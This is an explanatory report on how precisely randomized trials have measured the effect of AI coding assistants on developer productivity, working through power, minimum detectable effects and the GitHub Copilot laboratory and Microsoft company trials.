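# How precisely randomized trials have measured the effect of AI assistance on software work

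## What decides the smallest speedup a trial can detect

AI coding assistants use large language models to write, complete or edit code at a developer's request. Several research groups have run randomized trials to measure how much these tools change the speed or output of software work. The best known are a laboratory experiment with GitHub Copilot, company trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 firm, an internal trial at Google, and two trials in 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their estimates differ widely, and some of the difference could be chance. The less precise the trials are, the more of the difference chance could explain. A trial's precision depends mostly on how many developers took part and how much their working times varied.

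### Random assignment and the standard error

Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't is a poor guide to the AI's effect, because people who adopt a new tool early may have been faster to begin with or may have work that suits it. Random assignment removes this problem by using a lottery to decide who gets the tool (the treatment group) and who goes without it (the control group), so only chance separates the groups at the start. Bloom (2006), in *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research*, gives another reason to randomize: the laws of probability describe how much groups formed by chance alone are likely to differ.

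The standard error expresses that distance. It is the typical gap between a trial's estimate and the true value that comes from chance alone, for example because a few more of the quick developers happened to land in one group. For the difference between two group averages, the formula is:

SE = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of developers in the two groups, and σ is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical developer's time is from the group's average.

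In a hypothetical trial, 100 developers each do the same task once, 50 with AI and 50 without. The task takes 100 minutes on average without AI, and the standard deviation is 50 minutes in both groups, so times of 50 and 150 minutes would not be unusual without AI. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average times is 50 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 10 minutes.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many developers would only halve it, to 5 minutes. Researchers can also reduce σ. If they know something beforehand that predicts each developer's time, such as past speed, they can remove the predictable part from the comparison. In the version of the formula in Bloom's *Minimum Detectable Effects* (1995), the standard error falls as such information explains more of the variation. If it explains three quarters, the standard error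 halves, as it would with four times as many developers. Bloom also found that splitting the groups 70/30 instead of evenly raises the standard error by only 9%.

The formula assumes that developers are randomly assigned one at a time. If a company assigns whole teams instead, and teammates resemble each other, each extra teammate adds less information than a developer from another team would. In an example from J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network of economists who run randomized trials, assigning groups of 50 doubles the standard error even though only 7% of the variation lies between groups.

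### Confidence intervals and statistical significance

If the invented trial were run thousands of times with new developers each time, the estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect, and 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. A range extending 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, called the 95% confidence interval, would therefore contain the true effect in 95% of the runs. If one run finds that AI saved 25 minutes, its interval goes from 5.4 to 44.6 minutes.

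Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true effect over many repeated trials, not the probability that any single interval contains it. That rate holds only if the trial's other assumptions hold. The interval doesn't account for developers who dropped out or times recorded wrongly.

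An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero, which means it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the invented trial, the cutoff is 19.6 minutes. Papers often also report a P value, the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the tool had no effect and every other assumption held. An estimate at the cutoff has a P value of 0.05. A P value above 0.05 is not evidence that the tool has no effect, because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, noise can hide even a large effect in a small study.

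### The minimum detectable effect

Power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when the true effect has a given size. In 1995, Bloom proposed reporting the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect for which power is acceptable, by convention 80%.

The derivation takes two steps. A significant estimate has to clear the cutoff, 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true effect sat exactly on the cutoff, half of the estimates would land above it and half below, for a power of 50%. To get 80% of the estimates over the line, the true effect must lie further out, and in a bell curve 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. So the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors past the cutoff:

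MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

For the invented trial, this gives 28 minutes. The task takes 100 minutes without AI, so the smallest speedup the trial can reliably detect is a 28% reduction in time.

Bloom's worked example uses a multiplier of 2.49 (1.65 + 0.84) instead of 2.8 because he tested only for benefits, which he thought most evaluators of social programmes should do. A test for both speedups and slowdowns suits AI tools better, since they could plausibly slow people down. With very few participants, the multiplier rises somewhat above 2.8 because the standard error is itself uncertain.

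The trial stops being dependable somewhere around its minimum detectable effect of 28 minutes, but there is no sharp cutoff. It would almost certainly detect a true saving of 40 minutes. It would have a 29% chance of detecting a saving of 14 minutes, half the minimum detectable effect, and a 17% chance of detecting one of 10 minutes, which is one standard error.

The minimum detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting small effects takes very large samples. The invented trial would need about 780 developers to detect an effect of 10 minutes, and about 3,100 to detect one of 5 minutes. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) covers eight tests of changes to company websites, with a median of 2.4 million users, designed to detect changes of between 0.3% and 2.2%. Even these tests were too small to measure revenue per user within a practical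 time.

In software trials, a company can offer a tool but can't always get people to use it. If half of the treatment group starts using it, and nobody in the control group does, the average effect of the offer is half the effect of the tool. As J-PAL notes, the trial then needs four times the sample to detect the same effect of using the tool.

### What a trial could detect and what its result rules out

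A trial's power depends on its design and doesn't change with its result. The confidence interval does depend on the result, and it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. Statistical significance indicates only whether that interval excludes zero. People often confuse these, usually by reading a trial's power as a limit on the true effect.

Suppose the invented trial finds a saving of 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.6 minutes to a saving of 34.6. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. A true saving of 30 minutes is still compatible with the data because it lies inside the interval, even though the design had an 85% chance of detecting a saving of that size. The trial does rule out a saving of 40 minutes at the 95% level.

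*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) gives a starker example. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so it just misses significance. The test had 97% power to detect a true value of 4, but the result does not rule out 4 because 4 lies inside the interval.

If the invented trial had found a saving of 2 minutes, its interval would have run from −17.6 to 21.6 minutes. That result would also be nonsignificant, with the same design and power, but it would rule out the 28-minute saving that the 15-minute result left open. A significant estimate of 25 minutes, with an interval from 5.4 to 44.6, would show that the tool helps, but the saving could still be almost anywhere from slight to very large.

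### Why power needs a hypothesised effect

Power is calculated for a stated effect size, and some statistical software automatically prints the "observed power", which uses the effect the trial found. Hoenig and Heisey showed that this number doesn't help interpret a result, because it is only the P value in another form. In any trial, a P value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a nonsignificant result generally has low observed power. They also showed that the usual interpretation of observed power contradicts the P values. When two results are nonsignificant, people treat the one with higher observed power as stronger evidence of no effect, but its P value is smaller, which makes it weaker evidence of no effect.

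Observed power is also a bad estimate of true power. *Power to the Researchers* (Tian, Coupé and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a trial's true power is 50%, its observed power is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. In *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad*, a World Bank blog post, the economists McKenzie and Ozier simulate a trial with a true power of 11%. In one simulated run, the estimate points in the wrong direction and the observed power is 78%. When a surgical journal published a proposal that studies should routinely report observed power, Gelman (2018) replied in *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size* that doing so would lead to drastic overestimates.

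The problem with post-hoc power calculations is that they use the trial's noisy effect estimate, not that they are done after the trial. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating every calculation made after the data as suspect and every calculation made before them as sound. Tian and colleagues recommend taking the standard error from the finished trial and the effect size from outside it. McKenzie and Ozier do much the same when they multiply the published standard error by 2.8. The standard error varies far less than the effect estimate between repeats of a trial, so these methods fairly indicate what the design could detect, whether or not the result was significant.

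Hoenig and Heisey also criticise detectable effects calculated after a study is finished, but they object to using them as an upper bound on the true effect. That objection doesn't apply when the detectable effect only describes the design and the confidence interval provides the bound. As McKenzie and Ozier concede, the detectable effect adds no information beyond the standard error, but it makes trials easier to compare. Every minimum detectable effect below that is based on a trial's published standard error was calculated for this report as 2.8 times that standard error, not taken from the trial's paper.

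### Why significant results from weak trials are too large

Suppose AI really saves 10 minutes on the invented task. The trial has a 17% chance of a significant result, and an estimate must reach 19.6 minutes to be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least about twice the true saving, and the average significant estimate is two and a half times the true saving.

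In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12, which is harmless. It becomes a problem below 50% power, where the true effect is smaller than the cutoff for significance, so every significant estimate overstates it. One of their examples is a published claim that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Based on polling research, they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. On that assumption, the study had 6% power, and a significant result would exaggerate the effect 9.7 times on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

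A 2023 journal article reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the test with high statistical power and found little to no effect.

The bias arises only when readers or journals pick out the significant estimates, since the estimates from all repeats of a sound trial average out to the truth. Calculating the size of the exaggeration also requires a guess about the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study and which is hard to make for a new technology. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, noted with surprise that Gelman now sees these calculations as mostly rhetorical and would not use them as a method in practice. For a single trial, they are best taken only as a warning that a significant result from a weak trial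 probably overstates the true effect.

### Time reductions, speed multiples and throughput

Some software trials time individual tasks and report a time reduction. Others count units of finished work per week, often pull requests (sets of code changes a developer submits for review), and report a throughput gain. If task time falls by a fraction r, the speed multiple is 1/(1 − r), and the throughput gain is that multiple minus one.

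| Time reduction | Speed multiple | Throughput gain | Change in log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% | −0.105 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 25% | −0.223 |
| 33% (one third) | 1.50 | 50% | −0.405 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 100% | −0.693 |

The measures nearly agree for small effects but differ widely for large ones, so "50% faster" can mean two different things. The throughput column also holds only if developers spend all their time on work the tool speeds up and use the time they save to do more of it. If each pull request takes an hour of coding and an hour of meetings and review, a tool that halves the coding time cuts the total from 2 hours to 1.5, which raises throughput by 33% rather than 100%.

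The last column is there because researchers usually analyse the logarithm of task times. Most tasks are short, but a few take days, and those few can dominate an average in minutes. A speedup is also more naturally expressed as a percentage than as a fixed number of minutes. On the log scale, equal steps are equal percentage changes, so cutting a task from 2 hours to 1 counts the same as cutting one from 20 hours to 10. However, the result describes the typical proportional change and not the total hours saved, which depend heavily on the longest tasks.

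Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the estimate and of each end of its interval converts a log result back into a percentage. If a trial estimates a change of −0.22 with a standard error of 0.10, the interval on the log scale is −0.416 to −0.024. These convert to 0.80, 0.66 and 0.98, meaning that tasks take 80% as long with AI as without it, with an interval from 66% to 98%. The equivalent time reduction is 20%, with an interval from 2% to 34%, which is no longer symmetrical around the estimate as it was on the log scale.

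Minimum detectable effects convert to percentages in the same way. With a standard error of 0.10, the minimum detectable effect is 0.28 on the log scale, which corresponds to a 24% reduction in time or a 32% increase.

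## The GitHub Copilot laboratory experiment with 95 developers

In May and June 2022, researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT paid 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. They gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a developer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) report in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* that the developers with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. They believed this was the first controlled experiment to measure how AI tools affect productivity in professional software development. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) call the experiment's speedup the "canonical" figure in the literature in *Vibe Coding*, a review of the field.

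### One task, timed automatically

The researchers advertised on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and 95 of the 166 developers who received offers accepted. Most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and they averaged six years of coding experience. After the developers signed a contract, the researchers randomly assigned 45 to the treatment group and 50 to the control group. The treatment group watched a one-minute video about Copilot and received instructions for installing it. Apart from Copilot, the control group could use anything they normally would, including web search and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

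Both groups had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages, in JavaScript. It was a toy version that handled no network traffic and only had to read a request as text and return the correct response as text, with the right error code if the request was invalid or the file didn't exist. Each developer started from a private copy of skeleton code, with twelve automatic tests that they could see but not change. The recorded time ran from the creation of that copy until the developer first submitted code that passed all twelve tests, including any breaks.

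Developers who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and pay fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than 150 minutes. The job advertisement gave the maximum expected time as around an hour. It also named Copilot and mentioned that some people would work without it, so developers in the control group could tell that others had been given the tool.

Developers who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%, P = 0.0017). Those with Copilot worked an estimated 2.26 times as fast, which would be a throughput gain of 126% if developers did only tasks like this one. Peng and colleagues also call the result "a 55.8% increase in productivity", which confuses the reduction in time with the gain in throughput.

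### The 25 developers who did not finish

The time comparison includes only the 70 developers who finished the task, 35 in each group. The completion rate was 78% in the treatment group (35 of 45) and 70% in the control group (35 of 50). That difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 11 points in favour of the control group to 25 points in favour of the Copilot group.

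Random assignment made the original groups of 45 and 50 comparable, but it can't guarantee the same for the people who finished. If the developers who gave up were slow, the control group lost more of them, which lowered its average completion time and made the speedup look smaller. The bias could also go the other way if some developers quit because they found Copilot unhelpful, which would leave the treatment group with the people it suited best.

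Dropouts could change the size of the speedup a lot, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. By a rough calculation, if every developer who dropped out of either group would have needed five hours, the averages would have been 122 minutes with Copilot and 203 without, and the time reduction would fall from 56% to 40%. Eliminating the effect would take a much less likely scenario in which the ten missing Copilot users averaged nearly eight hours each, even if the missing control developers were no slower than those who finished.

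Comparing medians would have avoided some of this problem. Because more than half of each group finished, the researchers could have kept all 95 developers in the analysis by counting everyone who didn't finish as slower than everyone who did. They compared averages instead, which require an exact time for each person.

Five developers in the treatment group also never completed the sign-up for Copilot and started the task without it. Peng and colleagues don't report how many of the five were among the 35 with a recorded time. If some were, and the analysis counted them as treated, the estimate slightly understates the effect of using Copilot.

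### Which speedups the trial could have detected

The published 95% confidence interval is 68 percentage points wide. Dividing that width by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points, or about 28 minutes on a task that took the control group 161 minutes. The P value implies almost the same standard error.

Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 49%, which means cutting the average time from 161 minutes to about 83. An estimated time reduction smaller than about 34% would not have been statistically significant.

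The same standard error gives the trial's power against a range of true effects:

| True time reduction | Speed multiple | Average time with Copilot | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 145 minutes | 9% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 129 minutes | 21% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 113 minutes | 41% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 97 minutes | 64% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 80 minutes | 82% |

A 20% cut in time would be valuable to most companies, but the trial would have failed to detect an effect of that size about four times in five. The power figures for small effects are probably somewhat too high, because they use the standard error from a trial in which Copilot users were fast. If the tool had helped less, their times would probably have been longer and more spread out.

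The trial was this imprecise because developers' times varied widely. The standard error implies a standard deviation of about 115 minutes within the groups, which is larger than the difference between the two averages. Four developers, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that their results hold up without these four, but give no figures. Leaving them out would lower the control average to 143 minutes or less and the time reduction to about 50% or less. This is a harsh test because it removes slow developers from only the control group.

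The payment scale may have contributed to these long times. After 150 minutes, a developer would get $20 however much longer the task took, and so had no financial reason to hurry. The average control developer took longer than 150 minutes, while the average Copilot user finished when a faster time would still have paid more.

Very long completion times can also have little to do with the tool. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), another experiment with AI assistants, most participants finished a Java task within 300 minutes, but one took an estimated 13 hours. That person hadn't used Java for several versions and spent much of the time studying what had changed, thinking the work would be judged like a job application. With only 35 people in a group, one such time can noticeably change the average.

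The Copilot trial also had no earlier measure of each developer's speed to adjust for. Each developer did one task once, and the main result is a simple comparison of the two groups' averages.

### Why the interval extends to a ninefold speedup

Converted to speed multiples, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 9. The upper end looks extreme partly because speed multiples rise faster and faster as the time reduction approaches 100%. An 80% reduction makes a developer five times as fast, an 89% reduction nine times and a 95% reduction twenty times.

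The other reason is that the percentage interval seems to have been calculated by dividing an interval for the minutes saved, about 35 to 144, by the control group's average of 161 minutes, which reproduces the published figures. This treats the average as exact, although a few very slow developers in the control group made it especially uncertain. If Copilot really saved 144 minutes, the control group's true average would most likely be well above 161. For example, if the task took 215 minutes without Copilot and 71 with it, the saving would be 144 minutes, but the time reduction would be 67%, not 89%.

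An analysis on the log scale avoids this problem because it compares the two averages as a ratio and allows for uncertainty in both. Peng and colleagues didn't publish each group's standard deviation, but a rough version is possible if we assume that times, in minutes, varied no more among Copilot users than in the control group. That is plausible because the control group included the four slow developers. Under this assumption, the interval at its widest runs from a 21% to a 75% reduction in time, or from about 1.3 to 4 times as fast. The lower end hardly changes, but the upper end is no longer a ninefold speedup.

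Even the narrower interval leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. It ranges from Copilot saving a developer about a fifth of the time on this task to saving three quarters.

### What the result supports

The trial gives good evidence that Copilot made these developers faster at this task. If Copilot had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than 2 in 1,000 trials, and neither the slow control developers nor the dropouts can easily account for all of it. The trial had low power to detect a 20% reduction in completion time, but that doesn't weaken this evidence, and the published interval narrowly excludes a reduction of that size.

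The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the reduction was close to 55.8%. In a trial this imprecise, a statistically significant result is likely to overstate the effect unless the true effect is also large.

In a survey after the task, both groups estimated on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, though the control group was guessing after watching a demonstration video. Peng and colleagues call 35% an underestimate, but their measurement is too imprecise to show that. A 35% reduction in time lies well inside the confidence interval, and so does a 35% rise in speed, which is a 26% reduction in time.

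The trial provides even weaker evidence about who benefits most. Peng and colleagues suggest that Copilot could help people start careers in software, because less experienced developers seemed to gain more from it. But the P value for experience was 0.063, so this pattern wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Age and daily hours of coding were significant, with P values of 0.030 and 0.017, but the analysis included eight characteristics, so there is a fair chance that at least one would pass the 5% test by luck.

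It is also unclear how far the result extends to other work. Commenters in a forum discussion, *linkpost github copilot productivity experiment*, suspected that the task was unusually favourable to Copilot. Examples of simple HTTP servers are abundant online, JavaScript is among the languages with the most code to learn from, and most professional programming involves changing existing software, not writing new programs. Peng and colleagues cautioned that the benefits may vary between tasks and languages. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which reports a later trial by Google, describes the Copilot experiment as the most relevant earlier study.

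Later research supports the suspicion that laboratory tasks produce larger effects. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates of AI's effect on programming productivity, measuring each in standard deviations so that different outcomes could be compared. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory average was significantly different from zero. The Copilot trial's difference of 90 minutes is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is fairly typical for a laboratory experiment. The company average is also imprecise, so its lack of significance doesn't show that AI has no effect in companies.

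The trial didn't examine the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests. A developer who accepted a clumsy suggestion would count as successful if the code passed, even if it was slow, insecure or hard to maintain. GitHub later ran a separate experiment on code quality, *Ready to build high-quality code quickly?*, with 202 valid submissions from 243 recruited developers.

Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Sida Peng was at Microsoft, Eirini Kalliamvakou and Peter Cihon were at GitHub, and the fourth, Mert Demirer, was at MIT. GitHub first published the result in a blog post, *Research* (2022), five months before the paper. Automatic timing and tests left little room to favour Copilot when measuring the outcome. But people with an interest in the product chose the task and decided how to present the result, and the companies had more reason to publicise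 a large speedup than a disappointing result.

The experiment also tested a tool that developers have largely moved beyond. Copilot in 2022 ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and mainly autocompleted what a developer was typing. Coding agents, which spread from early 2025, can edit several files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. Using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by about 40%, and that autocomplete and agents together raised it by about 180%. That study compared matched developers rather than assigning tools at random, and commits don't measure time on a task, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to use the 2022 speedup as an estimate for current tools.

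## Microsoft's trial, where few developers took up the tool

The Copilot laboratory experiment timed one small task. Microsoft ran a much larger trial of the same tool on its own developers during months of their normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed this trial together with two others, at Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The study was first released as a working paper in 2024 and later appeared in *Management Science*. Its main result is a 26% rise in pull requests, pooled across the three companies.

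For Microsoft alone, the main estimate is that using Copilot raised pull requests by 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 53%. The trial started with 1,746 developers, 18 times as many as the laboratory experiment, but the interval is still wide, mainly because few of those offered Copilot used it for most of the trial. Developers' weekly output also varied a lot, and Microsoft assigned many of them in teams.

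### How Microsoft ran the trial

The trial began in the first week of September 2022, about three months after Copilot's public release and before ChatGPT came out. A lottery gave access to 50.4% of the developers, most of whom worked in the United States. Microsoft emailed this treatment group to introduce Copilot as a way to be more productive and invite them to sign up. It gave them no other instructions about their work and told the control group nothing.

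Microsoft collected the data to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and the six researchers analysed it. Two of them, Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, worked at Microsoft. The other four, Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Tobias Salz, worked at universities. Peng and Demirer had also worked on the laboratory experiment.

The final analysis covers 1,521 people, after Cui and colleagues removed 208 who weren't software developers, 16 who switched organisations and one who had adopted Copilot before the trial began.

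### Why the output of 1,521 developers is still noisy

Before the trial, developers in the control group completed 0.86 pull requests a week on average, with a standard deviation of 1.49. The count was zero in 63% of developer-weeks (one developer's record for one week). Some participants were senior managers who rarely write code, and even full-time programmers have weeks when they finish nothing. One developer-week had 892 pull requests.

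The standard deviation is 173% of the average. If the trial had compared these 1,521 developers for only one week, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been about 9%, and the minimum detectable effect about 25%. Watching them for 29 weeks would cut the standard error to under 2% if each developer's weeks were statistically independent. The published standard error for those weeks is 3.83%, partly because a developer's output is similar from week to week. Cui and colleagues compare each developer with their own earlier output, which removes permanent differences between people. This comparison can't remove changes during the trial, such as a developer's move to a project that involves little coding for months.

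The zeros also rule out the log scale, because zero has no logarithm. Cui and colleagues instead estimated the change in the number of pull requests and divided it by the control group's earlier average. A 27% increase therefore means about 0.24 more pull requests a week, or roughly one more a month.

Team assignment made the estimate less precise too. Microsoft assigned 616 developers individually and the other 1,130 in whole teams, which had 6.2 members on average. Keeping teams together makes developers in the control group less likely to benefit from a teammate's Copilot. But teammates often work on the same product and get busy at the same time. If 10% of the variation lay between teams, assigning teams of this size would raise the standard error by about 23%. In slides from October 2024, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) counted 688 separately assigned units among the 1,653 developers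 then in their sample. The published standard errors already account for team assignment.

### How low take-up diluted the effect

Only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks, perhaps because many overlooked the email. Microsoft sent reminders on 15 and 28 February 2023, and take-up rose to 42.5% within two weeks, but by then the trial was nearly over. Developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access, and some teams wanted Copilot because they were working on AI products. Microsoft ended the trial early and opened Copilot to everyone in April 2023. Cui and colleagues gave the end date as 3 May in an earlier draft.

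To measure the effect of the offer, Cui and colleagues used data from the first 29 weeks, before many people in the control group had Copilot. Over those weeks, the share of developers using Copilot averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. The gap was that small because the reminders came only about six weeks before the end of the period.

The offer raised pull requests by 3.91%, with a standard error of 3.83% and a 95% interval from −3.6% to 11.4%. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't, including the many who ignored the offer. If the offer did nothing for people who ignored it, the whole increase must have come from the roughly 18% who used Copilot because of it. Their output must have risen by much more than 3.91% to move the group's average that far:

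Effect of use = effect of the offer / take-up gap

Cui and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimate is 22.19%, which is roughly 3.91% divided by the adoption gap of about 0.18. Dividing the standard error by the same gap raises it from 3.83% to 22.02%, so the confidence interval runs from −21% to 65%. The minimum detectable effect is about 11% for being offered the tool and about 62% for using it.

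The division enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the P value is about 0.31 with or without it. Low take-up weakened the evidence by making the offer's effect small. If using Copilot raised a developer's output by 25%, the offer would raise the treatment group's average by only about 4.4%, or 0.04 pull requests a week. The trial had about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

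A gap of 0.18 in Copilot use between the two groups makes the standard error for the effect of use about 5.6 times as large as it would be if everyone in the treatment group used Copilot and nobody in the control group did. Offsetting that loss of precision would take about 31 (5.6 squared) times as many developers. Low take-up therefore reduces precision as much as cutting the sample from 1,521 developers to about 50 would.

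David McKenzie explains this inverse-square rule in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*. A take-up gap of 0.25 requires 16 times the sample that full take-up would, and a gap of 0.10 requires 100 times. He later added, in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, that power falls less steeply if the people who benefit most are also the most likely to sign up. In his example, halving take-up from 100% reduces power from 99.7% to 64.7% if signing up is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4% if the half who sign up are those who benefit most. If the Microsoft developers who took up the tool tended to be those who benefited most, the effect among users was larger and so easier to detect, but the standard error was no smaller.

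Doyle suggests in *Quick guide to power calculations* that one way to avoid the problem is to randomize people only after they have agreed to take part. About 44% of Microsoft's treatment group had signed up by the end of the 29 weeks. If the same share of the whole sample had volunteered before randomization, the company would have had about 670 people to divide between the groups. If nearly everyone offered the tool had then taken it up, and the volunteers' output had varied as much as everyone else's, the standard error for the effect of use would have been about 6% instead of 22%.

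### The effect of offering Copilot and the effect of using it

A company that expects the same take-up as in Microsoft's trial can use the intention-to-treat effect to predict the effect of offering Copilot. But Cui and colleagues caution against assuming that take-up will stay so low. By January 2024, 75.6% of the original treatment group and 64.0% of the control group had adopted Copilot. If 75.6% of a company's developers used it and each gained 22%, average output would rise by about 17%.

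The estimated effect of using Copilot applies only to developers who adopted it because of the offer, and they may not be typical. They might be junior developers who read every email and might gain more than average, or developers who write little code and might have more time to respond to the email but gain less. Cui and colleagues also count people as users from when they first sign up for or use the tool, even if they later stop, so the estimate may understate the benefit of continued use.

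The calculation also assumes that the offer affected output only by getting people to use Copilot. Even a small violation matters when take-up is low, because the calculation divides by the take-up gap. If the email's message about productivity by itself led people to submit 1% more pull requests, the estimated effect of use would rise by nearly 6 percentage points.

### Giving more weight to weeks with a larger take-up gap

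The take-up gap was about 8 percentage points early in the trial and about 42 after the reminders. By the inverse-square rule, a week with the larger gap contains about 28 times as much information about the effect of using Copilot. An analysis that treats all weeks equally wastes much of this extra information.

Suppose the gap in take-up between a trial's two groups is 8 points for the first 20 weeks and 42 points for the last 5. Each week's difference in outcomes between the groups has a standard error of 10%, and the noise is independent from week to week. If every week counts equally, the standard error for the effect of use is 13.5%. Using only the last 5 weeks reduces it to 10.6%, even though this discards four fifths of the data. Weighting each week by its take-up gap reduces it slightly further, to 10.0%, because the early weeks still provide some information.

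Cui and colleagues used these weights for their main estimate. They included data up to April 2024 because take-up still differed somewhat between the groups after the control group got access, but the weeks just before then count most. Weighting cut the standard error for the full period from 24.82% to 12.88%, about as much as having nearly four times as many developers would.

| Analysis | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Minimum detectable effect |
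|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, first 29 weeks | 3.91% | 3.83% | −3.6% to 11.4% | 11% |
| Use, first 29 weeks | 22.19% | 22.02% | −21% to 65% | 62% |
| Use, full period, unweighted | 10.53% | 24.82% | −38% to 59% | 69% |
| Use, full period, weighted | 27.38% | 12.88% | 2% to 53% | 36% |

The method gives some weeks more weight than others, adapting an idea that Coussens and Spiess (2021) studied for people in *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation*. They give more weight to people whose behaviour the offer is more likely to change. In their simulations, this makes estimates considerably more precise when these differences in response are predictable. But if the treatment helps some people more than others, the weighted analysis estimates a different average effect from the unweighted one.

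If Copilot's effect was constant over time, weighting some weeks more heavily than others only improves precision. If the effect changed, because Copilot improved or developers needed practice, the estimate mostly describes the effect in the spring of 2023. Many users then had only a few weeks' experience with the tool and had signed up only after a reminder.

### How much the significant result depends on the weighting

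With a standard error of 12.88%, an estimate must reach about 25% to be statistically significant. The weighted estimate of 27.38% is just above that threshold, with a P value of about 0.03. Weighting both raised the estimate and reduced its standard error. Even with the smaller standard error, neither the 10.53% estimate from the unweighted full-period analysis nor the 22.19% estimate from the first 29 weeks would have been significant.

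No public plan from before the trial shows which analysis the researchers intended to use. Peng (2024) registered the three trials on 7 October 2024, about a year and a half after Microsoft's ended, and left the minimum detectable effect blank. An early preview of the research, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reported a gain at Microsoft of between 12.92% and 21.83%, depending on the analysis. It also reported that the estimates were significant only when the analysis gave extra weight to periods when take-up differed between the groups.

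The weighting has a good statistical reason, and the weights depend on take-up, not on how many pull requests developers completed, so it is hard to see them as tailored to produce a particular result. Still, the researchers had several defensible analyses to choose from, and a P value of 0.03 would be stronger evidence if they had committed to one beforehand. The estimate also changed as they revised the sample. In the October 2024 slides, Cui and colleagues reported a weighted gain of 31.87% (standard error 14.36%) and an unweighted gain of 14.79% (standard error 21.95%).

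### Which gains the trial could detect or rule out

Even the weighted analysis had low power to detect gains that would matter to a company. It had about a 34% chance of detecting a true gain of 20% and a 64% chance of detecting one of 30%. If the true gain was 15%, any statistically significant positive estimate would overstate it by at least two thirds.

The interval rules out gains above 53%, including the 126% that the laboratory result would imply for developers who spent all their time on similar tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft's developers spent only part of their time on work that Copilot could speed up.

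Two other measures of output also rose, but neither increase is statistically significant by itself. Commits rose by 18.32% (standard error 11.25%), and builds, in which developers compile their code into a working program, rose by 23.19% (standard error 14.20%). A developer who happens to have a busy month will probably score higher on all three measures, so these increases aren't independent confirmations.

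Cui and colleagues found no evidence that code quality fell at Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by 9.88%, with a standard error of 3.28%. Several other quality measures were too imprecise to be very informative. The standard error for the number of review comments, for example, was 28%.

The trial provides less clear evidence on whether newer employees benefit more, although the paper's abstract highlights this pattern. In the weighted analysis, pull requests rose by 39% among developers newer to Microsoft and by 13% among longer-serving ones, but the P value for the difference was 0.21. The intention-to-treat analysis shows a highly significant difference, with a 15% gain for newer developers and a 5% loss for longer-serving ones. However, Copilot seems unlikely to have reduced the second group's output by 5% when so few of them were using it. Part of this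 difference may have another cause, such as new employees completing more work as they settle in.

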